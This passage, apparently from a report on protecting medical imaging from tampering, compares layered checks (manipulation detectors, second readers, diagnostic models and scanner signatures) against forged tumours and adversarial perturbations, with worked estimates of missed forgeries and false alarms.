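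Results elsewhere in computer security are mixed. An adaptive attack easily defeated a simple combined defence in *CARE* (2024), and *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cites earlier tests in which combinations did no better than single models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a larger set of detectors on 20 inputs that had defeated one detector of hidden instructions. The set blocked 14 of them even with its main classifier switched off. This is encouraging, but the inputs were not designed to get past the whole set.

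In a small medical study, *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) report that a combined defence for skin photographs blocked 72% of adversarial inputs. They report no attack aimed at the combination, so the same doubt applies to their result.

### Choosing when to act on an alarm

Every extra check also adds false alarms. If three checks each flag 5% of authentic scans, and their errors are independent, 14.3% of authentic scans (1 − 0.95³) get at least one flag.

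A hospital could reduce the burden by acting only when at least two checks flag a scan, or by sending a scan to a second reader when the clinician and a diagnostic model disagree. Suppose 30 of 10,000 scans contain a forged tumour, which is probably far more than a real hospital receives. Three manipulation detectors each miss 20% of forgeries and flag 5% of authentic scans. The clinician and the diagnostic model disagree on 10% of authentic scans. The table compares the three rules in two cases, one where the detectors' misses are independent and one where they are correlated because a third of the forgeries are good, as in the earlier example.

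| Rule | Forgeries flagged, independent misses | Forgeries flagged, correlated misses | Authentic scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three detectors raises an alarm | 30 | 28 | 1,422 |
| At least two detectors raise an alarm | 27 | 24 | 72 |
| Clinician and diagnostic model disagree | 1 | 1 | 997 |

When the checks tend to miss the same forgeries, waiting for two alarms instead of acting on one lets 4 more forgeries through but avoids 1,350 false alarms. It also raises the share of alarms that are correct from 2% to about a quarter. A hospital that screens every scan would probably prefer to wait for two alarms, while an insurer investigating one suspicious claim could reasonably act on one.

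This advantage depends on the detectors making different mistakes on authentic scans. If an unfamiliar scanner sets off all three, they may flag the same 5% of authentic scans, or about 499. Waiting for a second alarm would then save no work. Correlated mistakes reduce false alarms if a hospital acts on any alarm, but increase them if it waits for two.

The disagreement rule does so badly because both readers mistake the forged tumours for real ones. The figure of 1 in 30 comes from the lung-scan experiment by Mirsky and colleagues. A second reader of the remaining scan would probably report cancer too.

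The same rule works much better against perturbations. If someone perturbs 30 scans so that the model misses a plainly visible tumour in each, the clinician and model should disagree on all 30. If automation bias leads the clinician to accept the model's answer a third of the time, as in the Milan mammography experiment, only 20 disagreements remain. The hospital can avoid this loss by comparing the model's answer with a reading the clinician recorded before seeing that answer.

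Results also depend on how reviewers handle alarms. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, sending all alarms to an analyst, rather than 12% of them, cut false alarms from 12.6% to 0.7%. But detection fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the simulated analysts dismissed 10% of the real attacks they reviewed.

Radiologists would probably dismiss more forgeries than that if they had only the image. In the July 2026 X-ray study, they recognised 45% of the fakes. At that rate, a reviewer would confirm only about 13 of the 28 forgeries flagged in the example. Comparing the file with the scanner's copy, or scanning the patient again, would be better.

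### Layered checks in clinical practice

Hospitals have tested combinations of radiologists and AI on ordinary errors. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools looked for bleeding in 3,902 head scans. All five called 3,517 scans negative. Reviewers examined the other 385 and confirmed bleeding in 176. In eight of those, both radiologists missed bleeding that at least one AI tool found.

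The combination helped those eight patients, but the study can't show how many bleeds all five readers missed, because nobody reviewed the scans on which they agreed. Knight and Leveson criticised the same practice in software testing, where engineers assumed an answer was correct if two programs gave it. For a hospital worried about forgery, the scans on which all readers agree may be the most important to sample.

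Reviewing disagreements can be a lot of work for little benefit, as in the lung-nodule study by Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues. A hospital that used disagreement to detect forgery would need to define it more narrowly, for example as a large tumour that appears in only one of the two readings.

Trials may also underestimate the work involved. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old readings can underestimate how many cases need a further opinion, and that real data on disagreements between AI and radiologists are scarce.

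Disagreement is more informative when several people contradict the machine. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. Few hospitals can have seven radiologists read every X-ray, but an insurer might ask for several opinions on an expensive claim.

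In the same study, agreement between the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because more of them were right, but radiologists who have all seen the same AI output may also share its mistakes. A second reader should therefore form an opinion before seeing the AI's output.

The second reader also needs information that the attacker has not changed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a commercial service that compares AI findings with written reports. A radiologist employed by the AI company reviews the discrepancies and returns the important ones to the hospital for another review. The company's radiologist has no access to earlier images, which might be the only evidence that someone had removed a tumour from the current one.

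None of these studies included manipulated scans. They show how people and AI tools correct each other's ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would choose the cases on which both fail.

### Three pairs of checks

How much a second check adds depends on the attack. The table shows which checks in three possible pairs could provide evidence of manipulation. It applies if the hospital verifies signatures just before anyone uses the scan and rejects unsigned scans.

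| Attack | Two diagnostic models | Diagnostic model and manipulation detector | Manipulation detector and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic tumour added to the stored scan | Neither | Detector | Both |
| Realistic tumour added before the scanner signs | Neither | Detector | Detector |
| Perturbation added to the stored scan | The second model, if the attack does not transfer | Detector, unless it shares the model's weakness | Both |
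| Another patient's authentic, signed scan | Neither | Neither | Signature, if it covers the patient's identity |

Diagnostic models can't help detect a perfect forgery, however many are combined, because every combination of results is as common among such forgeries as among authentic scans of diseased patients. For example, two models with sensitivities of 95% and 90% will both give a positive result for at least 85% of the forgeries. Their results will differ for some of the rest, but they will differ just as often for real cancers.

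Confidence scores based on several models have the same limitation. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that rates how much to trust a commercial tool's answer on each head scan. In a test on 2,919 examinations, it successfully sorted the tool's answers by confidence. But if someone forged a convincing haemorrhage, the models might all report it and give the false finding a high rating.

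Two diagnostic models are more useful against perturbations, particularly if they have different architectures and training data. Bortsova and colleagues found that such differences made attacks designed for one model less likely to work on another. The benefit shrinks if the attacker has both models and can design one perturbation to fool both.

Pairing a diagnostic model with a manipulation detector protects better against forged tumours, but almost all the protection comes from the detector. If the detector misses 20% of forgeries and the diagnostic model confirms nearly every forged tumour, the pair still misses nearly 20%. Work by Yao and colleagues suggests that a detector used against perturbations should not rely on the diagnostic model's internal activity.

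A detector and a signature have the best chance of failing independently because they fail for different reasons. A detector misses a forgery that looks too much like an authentic scan, while a signature fails if the attacker can change the scan before the scanner signs it or can use the signing key. Making a fake tumour more realistic can help it get past the detector, but it doesn't make an invalid signature valid.

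Suppose the detector misses 20% of forgeries and 10% of attackers can change a scan before it is signed. If access is unrelated to forging skill, 2% of attacks pass both checks. But people who can get inside a scanner may also be better forgers. If the detector misses 60% of their forgeries, 6% of attacks pass both checks.

The average matters little to a hospital facing one of those attackers, because the signature will always be valid. The detector is then the only check left, and it will miss 60% of the forgeries. To catch the ones it misses, the hospital would need evidence from outside the scanner, such as a repeat scan on a different machine.
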